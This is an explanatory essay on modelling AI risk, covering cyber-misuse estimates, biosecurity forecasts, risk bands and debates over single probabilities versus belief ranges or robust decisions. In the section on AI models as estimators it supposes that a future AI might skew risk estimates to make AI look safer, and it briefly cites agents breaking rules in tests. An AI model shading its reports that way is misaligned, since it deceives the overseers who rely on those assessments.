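Few published models explain how AI's hacking abilities would cause harm, according to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. The most extensive attempt is SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, in which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Their indicators were Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They compared a world without useful AI to one where attackers have the best AI systems of October 2025, and to one where attackers have a system that solves every task in both benchmarks.

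Expected yearly damage with the 2025 systems was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates for the hypothetical system were significantly higher still. Murray and colleagues publish the sizes of these increases so that others can dispute them, but advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The largest relative increase from the 2025 systems was in phishing by amateurs, where criminals deceive people with fake messages. But neither benchmark tests whether a system can deceive people, so the estimate assumes that a system that solves hacking puzzles also writes persuasive emails. That is probably true, but it means the benchmark scores contribute little to the estimate.

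In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, the expected damage fell. One reason the estimators gave was that current AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall probably has nothing to do with AI, because Murray and colleagues found that their estimators often narrowed skewed ranges by leaving out rare disasters. Suppose the baseline is a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $50 million, which averages $5.9 million. An estimator who now answers "about $2 million" has doubled the most likely figure but cut the average by two-thirds, because the answer ignores the possible $50 million loss.

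The main driver of the increase varied from scenario to scenario. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI also didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. These differences make it hard for a company to rely on a single warning sign.

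All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so there is no obvious one to measure first, and learning the true value of any one would leave most of the uncertainty in the total. The uncertainty grew with the AI system's abilities in almost every scenario. In the one scenario that human experts assessed, their answers were so skewed that the average damage was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, because a minority of very bad results determined the average.

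### AI models as estimators

That scenario was ransomware aimed at small firms, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert would need to give 50 estimates for a complete set, each with a range and a written reason. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible ones.

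Murray and colleagues compared AI estimates with those of human experts on the ransomware scenario. For probabilities, the AI estimates were on average within 6% of the human ones and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the AI estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, so if the AI estimates for attackers, attempts and damage are each half as large as the human ones, the total is an eighth as large. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the AI estimates.

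The AI estimators also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable system. This makes no sense, because the instructions said that a system able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline they had been shown, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The five AI experts' estimates varied less than the humans' did, but all five experts were the same model, so they probably share its errors. The uplift in eight of the nine scenarios therefore depends on one AI model's estimates. In the only scenario where anyone could check those estimates against humans', they were much more optimistic.

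Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since the systems producing the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. A future system that recognised the purpose of the questions might have reason to make AI look safer than it is. Jackson and colleagues still don't want to rule the method out, because people who understand both AI and a field such as electricity grids are scarce and expensive. An obvious next step is to have AI models estimate quantities that somebody can look up later, and see whether the estimates are calibrated.

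### Would it be better to ask for the total?

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that the multiplication was worthwhile. The commenter argued that experts who know a new AI system's capabilities will do better to estimate the yearly damage directly, because they can then allow for effects that the model leaves out. For example, profitable attacks attract more criminals, and victims spend more on defence as their losses mount.

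This could matter a lot in the fraud example, where AI raises the expected damage per attempt from $10,000 to $22,500. If the criminals' takings rise in proportion, each attempt becomes more than twice as rewarding, and it is hard to believe that the number of groups would grow by only 20%. But the victims would also lose four times as much as before, and would surely respond.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier. When people estimate a total, each may be imagining a different attack, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the question. A company also can't learn from a single total which step to defend. The commenter was unimpressed that experts agree more on narrow questions. If they agree about every part and still disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the modellers combined the parts, and the calculation hides that disagreement.

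The older experiments on decomposition don't settle whether estimating the parts gives a more accurate total than estimating it directly. SaferAI's experts report that the parts are easier to estimate, but the errors in those estimates may not be independent. The experts disagreed most about the quantities, and someone who overestimates what AI adds to one quantity may well overestimate what it adds to the others. SaferAI would like to collect direct estimates of the total as well and use them to correct the model, but says it has lacked the time and the money to pay experts. Until it collects them, the breakdown is more useful for locating disagreements than for predicting a total.

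### From a virology test to an epidemic

In a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute went more directly from a test score to an estimate of harm. It asked experts in biology and biosecurity, and a group of superforecasters, for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. With safeguards on both AI models and the sale of synthetic DNA, the second estimate fell to about 0.4%.

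Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but an AI system had already reached it by the time the study appeared.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the yearly risk is now 1.5% unless the safeguards are in place. But an expert who learns that AI passed the test years early could conclude either that AI is more dangerous than she thought or that the test is easier to pass without the skills that make a virologist dangerous. Her conditional estimate assumed a certain connection between the score and those skills, which she now has reason to re-examine. We also can't settle the question from history, because by the rule of three it would take 200 years without such an epidemic to rule out a yearly risk of 1.5%.

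A randomised trial published in 2026 tested the connection more directly. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the whole series, compared with nearly 7% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that an AI with a high test score won't necessarily turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that AI gives them no help. Those percentages correspond to roughly four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI reducing a novice's chance of success by almost four-fifths or nearly tripling it. Newer AI models might help more, and the trial did not study trained biologists, who would presumably need different help.

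The trial checks one link in a risk model's chain. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of partial validation, which compares a trial's result with the model's estimate for that link before the result is added to the model. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes a study of the same type, which AISI commissioned to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Trials can't cover every link, since researchers can't, for example, randomly assign a state's intelligence officers to work with or without AI.

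### Bands instead of exact figures

If the inputs are this uncertain, a dollar figure may look more exact than it is. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a coarser approach in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors first review an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, the tools it can use and the areas of life it could affect, and trace how each might lead to harm. They then assign each scenario a likelihood band and a severity band, and a matrix converts the pair into one of ten risk levels. Each band covers an order of magnitude or more. Britain's National Risk Register uses a similar matrix to compare dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

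For the likelihood, Murray and colleagues report that Wisakanto's group suggests this formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Multiplying invented values of 90%, 10% and 1% gives 0.09%, which would fall in a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. An assessor who prefers 5% for the middle term gets 0.045%, which is in the same band, so the choice between 5% and 10% doesn't matter here. Near a boundary, however, a trivial disagreement can put the result in a different band.

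Wide bands also don't protect against errors that multiply. If an assessor knows each of the three terms only to within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 1,000, or three bands. Risk levels are also ranks in Stevens's sense, so nobody can add up ten scenarios at level 4 to find out whether together they are worse than one at level 7. A government deciding whether to allow an AI system needs to know that total. Bands suit a first pass over many dangers, from which an analyst can pick a few to model in more detail.

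### Imagining disasters and pricing them

Both approaches need a list of things that could go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think this is where AI differs most from medicine. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often a new drug causes it. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on past events sees only the first group, a limitation Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

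They start from a standard insurance formula. If N is the number of disasters up to time t, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses from each, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

A disaster that occurs once in 50 years on average and costs $2 billion adds $40 million to the expected yearly loss. The calculation leaves out any disaster that nobody has thought of, however likely it is, because nobody has estimated its probability or cost.

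One proposed remedy is to have one team write detailed scenarios and another, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the teams repeat the process. Over time, they identify some disasters they had not previously imagined.

They argue that the two teams should be independent. This seems wise, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, and the story's author may be the least likely to notice. A separate estimate can also calm people down if it shows that a frightening story requires several unlikely events in a row. The exact story will almost certainly never happen, so underwriters need to estimate the probability of anything similar, and somebody has to decide what counts as similar. The same question arises for SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios, since each represents many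 attacks that differ in detail.

Carpenter and colleagues use American terrorism insurance as a precedent. The government sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack on Atlanta, including the street corner and wind direction, and asks what it would cost them. This is a good precedent for estimating losses, because insurers know which buildings they cover. But the government tells them to assume the attack happens, so the exercise is no precedent for estimating how likely a new kind of disaster is, which is the harder half of the problem for AI.

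### Unlisted scenarios, hidden links and missing data

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. Some of its contributors also worked on SaferAI's method or the banded one, so their criticisms come from people who want risk models to succeed.

A model that covers only some scenarios may provide no more than a lower bound on the risk. How much this matters depends on the decision. If the listed scenarios already add up to more damage than a regulator will accept, the regulator can refuse permission without knowing about the rest. If they add up to less, the regulator still can't conclude that the AI system is safe enough. A partial list can also help a company compare two defences, as long as the missing scenarios wouldn't change which one ranks higher.

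Dependence between factors is hard to model. Five factors form 10 possible links, and ten factors form 45. Most current models treat the factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is usually good at the others. Modellers could add the links, but experts would have to estimate them, and bad estimates could make the model worse. Some participants therefore doubted that more detailed models are worth building with the present data. They suggested running several simple models with different assumptions and looking at where the results agree. If two models give very different damage figures but both rank one defence above another, the ranking may be good enough to act on. This agreement would be less reassuring if both models relied on the same few experts.

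The most serious problem is validation. Analysts can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes that worry AI modellers haven't happened. Analysts can still vary an uncertain input to see how much the result changes. This shows them where a mistaken input would affect the result most, but not whether the model is accurate.

Everyday cybercrime is more promising for checking estimates, because it happens all the time. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures don't change, its builders should review it. But damage estimates differ widely between sources, and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI was involved. As criminals come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to find out what they could have done without it, so the baseline in SaferAI's third step will increasingly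 be a guess.

Under Measure 3.3 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the code and provide the most advanced models must carry out "systemic risk modelling". The code also calls for them to estimate those risks. It calls for state-of-the-art methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. One company could therefore submit a simulation with results in dollars per year and another a risk level from 1 to 10, and a regulator couldn't tell which of their AI systems was more dangerous. California's SB 53 is more specific about the harm, requiring developers to assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single event. A benchmark score alone can't show whether an AI system poses such a risk.

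## Whether one probability is the right form for the answer

A regulator deciding whether to allow a dangerous AI system may want one figure, such as a 5% chance that people lose control by 2070. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on such figures. Others accept that governments have to act on uncertain judgements, but think a single probability is a poor way to express them.

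### The case against using the number

If two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, people would ask how they knew before acting on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways.

- **Past cases.** An insurer can point to thousands of accidents involving similar drivers.
- **A trusted theory.** Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the skies.
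- **A proven record.** A forecaster who can't explain her estimate can show that her earlier ones were good.

They argue that extinction from AI has none of these. No past event resembles it closely enough. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match the human brain's computing power, but those estimates don't show whether people would lose control of it. And a good record of forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting AI. They call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. In one of the forecasters' scenarios, AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

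Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from what governments owe the public. A government that stops companies from releasing their AI models openly deprives everyone who would have used them, so it has to justify its estimate of the risk in a way that a tipster doesn't have to justify his odds on a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

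Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials know what to do with these probabilities. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect an optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower. They think experts' precise-looking numbers express only vague fears, and that officials take nothing more specific from them.

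Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the present estimates of extinction risk lack support. Critics sometimes miss the limits of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can inform policy. They also don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions.

That complaint applies most strongly to a single total probability. There is evidence for some steps in the chain leading to a catastrophe, such as AISI's count of test runs in which agents broke the rules, but almost none for the last steps, so the total rests mostly on judgement. The argument about track records is weaker, because a well-designed test could reveal whether a forecaster habitually overestimates the probability of rare events.

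### Deciding without a number

Carlsmith replies that people who care about the future often make bets about it even if they never state a forecast. Suppose a government rejects a rule that would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%, since half of 0.2% of $10 trillion is $10 billion. By rejecting the rule, the government behaves as if the chance were lower.

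This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that declining to estimate a risk is neutral, but it doesn't give the public the reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. The 0.2% is also only a limit, and it depends on guesses about the damage and how well the rule would work. An official might accept a higher risk and still reject the rule because she thinks people have a right to publish software.

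Narayanan and Kapoor also make an uncertain judgment about existential risk when they claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. A commenter on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The commenter agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to also help if it is high.

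Another commenter pointed out that a probability of doom leaves out what people are doing to prevent it. One can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and companies already try to make it controllable in order to sell it. Probabilities can still be useful here, though the commenter concluded otherwise, because a government can ask for two estimates, one with a proposed rule and one without. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked about epidemics with and without safeguards. There is less reason to adopt a rule that would lower the risk from 10% to 9.9% than one that would lower it from 1% to 0.5%.

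### Whether words would be better

Carlsmith gives numbers mostly because he thinks phrases such as "significant risk" communicate less. One official may take "highly unlikely" to mean a one in four chance, while another takes it to mean one in fifty. Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* makes the same point. A 5% and a 25% chance of reaching Mars by 2050 are both "unlikely", but a space agency might plan differently for each.

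The philosopher Toby Ord adds that numbers make it easier to prove someone wrong. In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted on the web page *estimation*, he writes that he would "love to be pinned down" so that others can improve on his estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports that he intends them only to show the right order of magnitude.

Khan's 15% shows both a benefit and a limit of answering with one probability. If she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have noticed how much risk she considered compatible with optimism. But nobody could tell from the number why she believed it, or what she thought the government should do about a 15% risk. Carlsmith's and Soares's totals had the same weakness until the two writers compared their premises.

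### The *Challenger* comparison

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that risk managers often have to rely on contested expert judgement. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol warned that freezing weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. Thiokol's managers recommended a delay but gave in when NASA officials objected. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had large statistical trials to draw on.

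The case does show that a decision-maker may have to act on expert judgement without such trials. But the engineers had data on the seals, a specific account of how they could fail, and a temperature forecast, all of which their superiors could have checked without accepting any estimate of the overall risk. The comparison therefore also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons. Price acknowledges other differences. The engineers had designed the system they were worried about, and NASA had procedures for hearing them, whereas AI had no comparable institutions when he wrote.

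Price's general principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. One objection is that anyone could then block any project by describing a big enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, because they reject those probabilities.

Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude limit on the acceptable risk from AI. Nobody could show by testing that an AI system meets this standard, because the rule of three would require about 30 million trials without a catastrophe, and it isn't clear what would count as a trial.

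Price and his opponents disagree less than they seem to. Both think risking the worse mistake should require more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about governments restricting a useful technology without good reason, while Price was criticising the journal *Nature* for telling people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. A small chance of disaster can justify studying a danger without justifying a ban.

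### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts report more than one number. He thinks a single probability doesn't show how much of an expert's uncertainty is due to ignorance.

In his example, you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Three questions about the next roll have different answers.

| Question | Faces that count | Answer |
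|---|---|---|
| How much evidence is there for a star? (Belief) | the star you have seen | 1/6, or 17% |
| How much room does the evidence leave for a star? (Plausibility) | the star and the three unknown faces | 4/6, or 67% |
| How likely is a star, judging by the faces you have seen? (probability) | one star out of three seen faces | 1/3, or 33% |

Plausibility is 1 minus the Belief that the event will not happen, here 1 − 2/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of the die you know nothing about. If you turned over the other three faces, the gap would close and all three answers would be the same.

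Lohn writes this state of knowledge as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is the certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

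Two experts with these triplets would both say "25%", even though the first thinks she has all the relevant evidence and that most of it points to safety, while the second has almost no evidence either way. An official might reasonably ask the first expert what can be done about the danger, and pay for research before relying on the second expert's estimate.

The same arithmetic could make a disagreement look larger than it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week collaboration, the sceptics put the risk from AI at about 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn points out that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody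 asked the participants for triplets, and Lohn thinks their actual arguments point to different levels of Belief.

His formula can give unstable or extreme probabilities when ignorance is high. If the second expert in the table found a little more evidence of danger and her triplet became [0.004, 0.003, 0.993], her probability would jump from 25% to 57%. If an expert has weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, as in [0.25, 0, 0.75], the formula gives 100%.

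### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. To combine their views, an analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they are certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst then multiplies every part of one triplet by every part of the other:

- Both say catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
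- Both say no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the 0.29 and scales up the rest, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the 0.29 as ignorance instead, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same papers, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which resembles an average.

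| What the rest of each expert's answer means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, but the analyst trusts each expert only 30% | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, with 30% trust | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same, with 30% trust | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

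The experts gave the same two numbers in every row, so the large differences come from the analyst's choices. Lohn calls the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results an important shortcoming.

The best-known strange result of Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whose example involved two doctors and a diagnosis. In an AI version, one expert gives a 99% probability that AI will never become very powerful and 1% that it will take over. Another gives 99% that AI will become very powerful but stay under control, and 1% that it will take over. Takeover is the only outcome that neither expert rules out, so combining their views with Dempster's rule gives it a probability of 100%, although both experts thought it very unlikely.

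The experts are partly at fault, because each gave zero probability to the outcome the other thought most likely. If each had given that outcome 1% and their own favourite 98%, the combined probability of takeover would be 0.5%. Even so, a rule whose result falls from 100% to 0.5% after such a small change is dangerous to use on rough guesses about AI.

Lohn concedes that experts may estimate Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probabilities, which they have had more practice estimating. His more modest suggestion, which doesn't need the formulas, is that an official who hears a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it.

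### What probabilities can already express

A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with probabilities, can reply that the die needs no new theory. Suppose that before you saw any faces, you considered every possible share of stars equally likely, as Laplace did for unknown rates. After you have seen one star and two blanks, the possibilities are:

| Stars among the three hidden faces | Your probability | Chance of rolling a star |
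|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 1/6 |
| 1 | 34% | 2/6 |
| 2 | 26% | 3/6 |
| 3 | 11% | 4/6 |

The chance of rolling a star runs from 1/6 to 4/6, the same range as Belief to Plausibility, but the distribution also gives the probability of each value in between. Its average, 37%, is the fair price of a bet on a star. You could also calculate how much turning over another face is worth.

Probabilities can also express how firmly someone holds a view. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* notes that 50% is the right answer both for a fair coin and for a coin that may be biased either way. The 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask. The amount of evidence also affects how far the estimate moves after another toss. Under Laplace's rule, one more head moves it from 50% to 50.5% for a coin that has landed heads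 in 50 of 100 tosses, and from 50% to 67% for a coin that nobody has tossed before.

The weak point is the starting assumption. If you had instead assumed that someone tossed a coin to decide each face of the die, the average would have been 42%, and nothing you have seen favours either assumption. Lohn objects that using probability distributions imposes this kind of structure without justification. People disagree about the starting assumptions for AI far more than they would about those for a die.

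### Sets of probabilities

Some philosophers would keep all the reasonable starting assumptions and use a set of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee, in which each member has precise opinions and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs.

A standard argument for using a set of probabilities is a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for each colour makes both choices right, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. With a set of probabilities, red has a probability of 1/3 and blue has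 anything from 0 to 2/3, and a person may prefer bets whose odds they know.

Sets of probabilities also arise when an analyst knows each part of a model but not how the parts are connected. Suppose an AI company has two safeguards that each fail 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.25% of the time. If nobody knows whether they are independent, the evidence shows only that both fail together between 0 and 5% of the time. A company that gave a single figure in that range would be claiming knowledge it doesn't have.

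The difficulty comes when someone has to act. In an invented example, AI might do $1 trillion of damage, and one expert puts the chance at 1% and another at 20%. Testing every new system would cost $12 billion and remove 70% of the risk, while restricting development would cost $50 billion and remove all of it.

| Option | Expected cost at a 1% risk | Expected cost at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10 billion | $200 billion |
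| Test every system | $15 billion | $72 billion |
| Restrict development | $50 billion | $50 billion |

The philosopher Isaac Levi would allow any option that is best according to at least one member of the set. With only these two experts in the set, his rule permits doing nothing or restriction but excludes testing, which both experts rank second. The statistician Peter Walley favoured a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better according to everyone. This permits all three, so it doesn't help the government choose. A cautious government could compare the worst cases and pick restriction, but the 1% expert's opinion would then hardly matter.

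People who use a set of probabilities instead of a single one can also turn down a sure gain. In an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, one bet wins $15 if an event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But someone whose probability for the event ranges from 10% to 80% may refuse each bet when it is offered, because each has an expected loss at some probabilities in that range. Elga concludes that probabilities should be precise. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga's argument does not establish this.

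Representing uncertainty as a set of probabilities can make it impossible to learn from evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might include every possible opinion in the set, so that the chance of heads ranges from 0 to 100%. Some of these opinions will be so resistant to evidence that even a hundred heads in a row hardly changes them, and the range will stay as wide as before. Vallinder discusses this problem in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. If an official's range for AI risk were 0 to 100% for the same reason, no safety test could narrow it.

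The other problem, called dilation, is that learning something can widen your range. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and your range for some claim about AI is 0 to 100%. A truthful friend tells you only that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. The chance of heads must now equal the chance that the claim is true, so your 50% for heads widens to 0 to 100%. The same would happen if the friend had told you the reverse. With a single probability for each claim, you could never expect an observation to leave you more uncertain.

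In a thesis on scientific uncertainty, Bradley defends sets of probabilities against the dilation objection, but he calls his conclusions about climate decisions "largely negative". A set of probabilities represents the uncertainty honestly, but the decisions are still hard, which he thinks is inevitable when uncertainty is so severe.

### Looking for actions that hold up

Analysts at RAND developed robust decision making for long-term planning problems on which experts disagree. They simulate each option under many combinations of assumptions, without first deciding how likely each combination is. They then look for the conditions under which an option fails badly, change the option to protect against them, and run the simulations again. A commenter on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* recommended this approach as a better starting point for such debates.

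One way to compare the options is by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available. In the example above, doing nothing costs $150 billion more than restriction if the risk is 20%, while restriction costs $40 billion more than doing nothing if the risk is 1%. Testing has the smallest worst-case regret because it is never more than $22 billion worse than the best option.

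A single probability would often lead to the same choice. Testing has the lowest expected cost whenever the risk is between 1.7% and 12.7%, so the government doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 3% or 10%, only whether it is below 1.7% or above 12.7%. Soares's estimate of 77% would put it far above that range.

Robustness also depends on which futures the analysts include. If they raised the upper estimate from 20% to anything above 26%, testing would have a larger maximum regret than restriction. One pessimistic expert could therefore change the recommendation. To prevent this, the analysts would have to decide which estimates are too extreme to count, which is a judgement about probability. They must also assume that testing removes 70% of the risk, and that assumption may matter more than the probability estimates.

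Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend making it a policy goal to reduce uncertainty and preparing society to withstand catastrophes, an approach they call resilience. They did not try to put probabilities on their predictions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts resilience with "the false comfort of prediction". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

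Resilience is attractive against dangers such as cyberattacks because better defences also stop human criminals. It is less clear that it would help against an AI system that could overcome those defences. A policy that works well whether the risk is 0.01% or 1% isn't robust for someone who thinks the risk is 50% and that the policy would fail.

### Which form for which decision

| Decision | Useful form | Reason |
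|---|---|---|
| A funder divides its own money among many projects | one probability for each project | it has to rank the projects, and it needn't justify every estimate to the public |
| A funder considers paying for research into a risk | a distribution | the research is valuable only if it could move the estimate enough to change a decision |
| An adviser tells a minister how much is known | a probability, with the evidence for and against | the minister can tell strong evidence from ignorance |
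| A divided panel advises on a choice | each member's estimate | the panel can check whether the disagreement affects the choice |
| A government chooses among precautions | a comparison across many futures | it may find one that most sides can accept |

A ban or other restriction on AI development is harder to fit into the table, because it imposes heavy burdens on people who may not believe in the danger. One probability isn't enough for that decision, however carefully estimated. The government would need estimates of the risk with and without the restriction, and reasons that opponents can examine. If the restriction looks worthwhile only at the top of the range of estimates, the government should say so. It could also begin with a temporary measure and state in advance what evidence would lead it to end or extend the measure.
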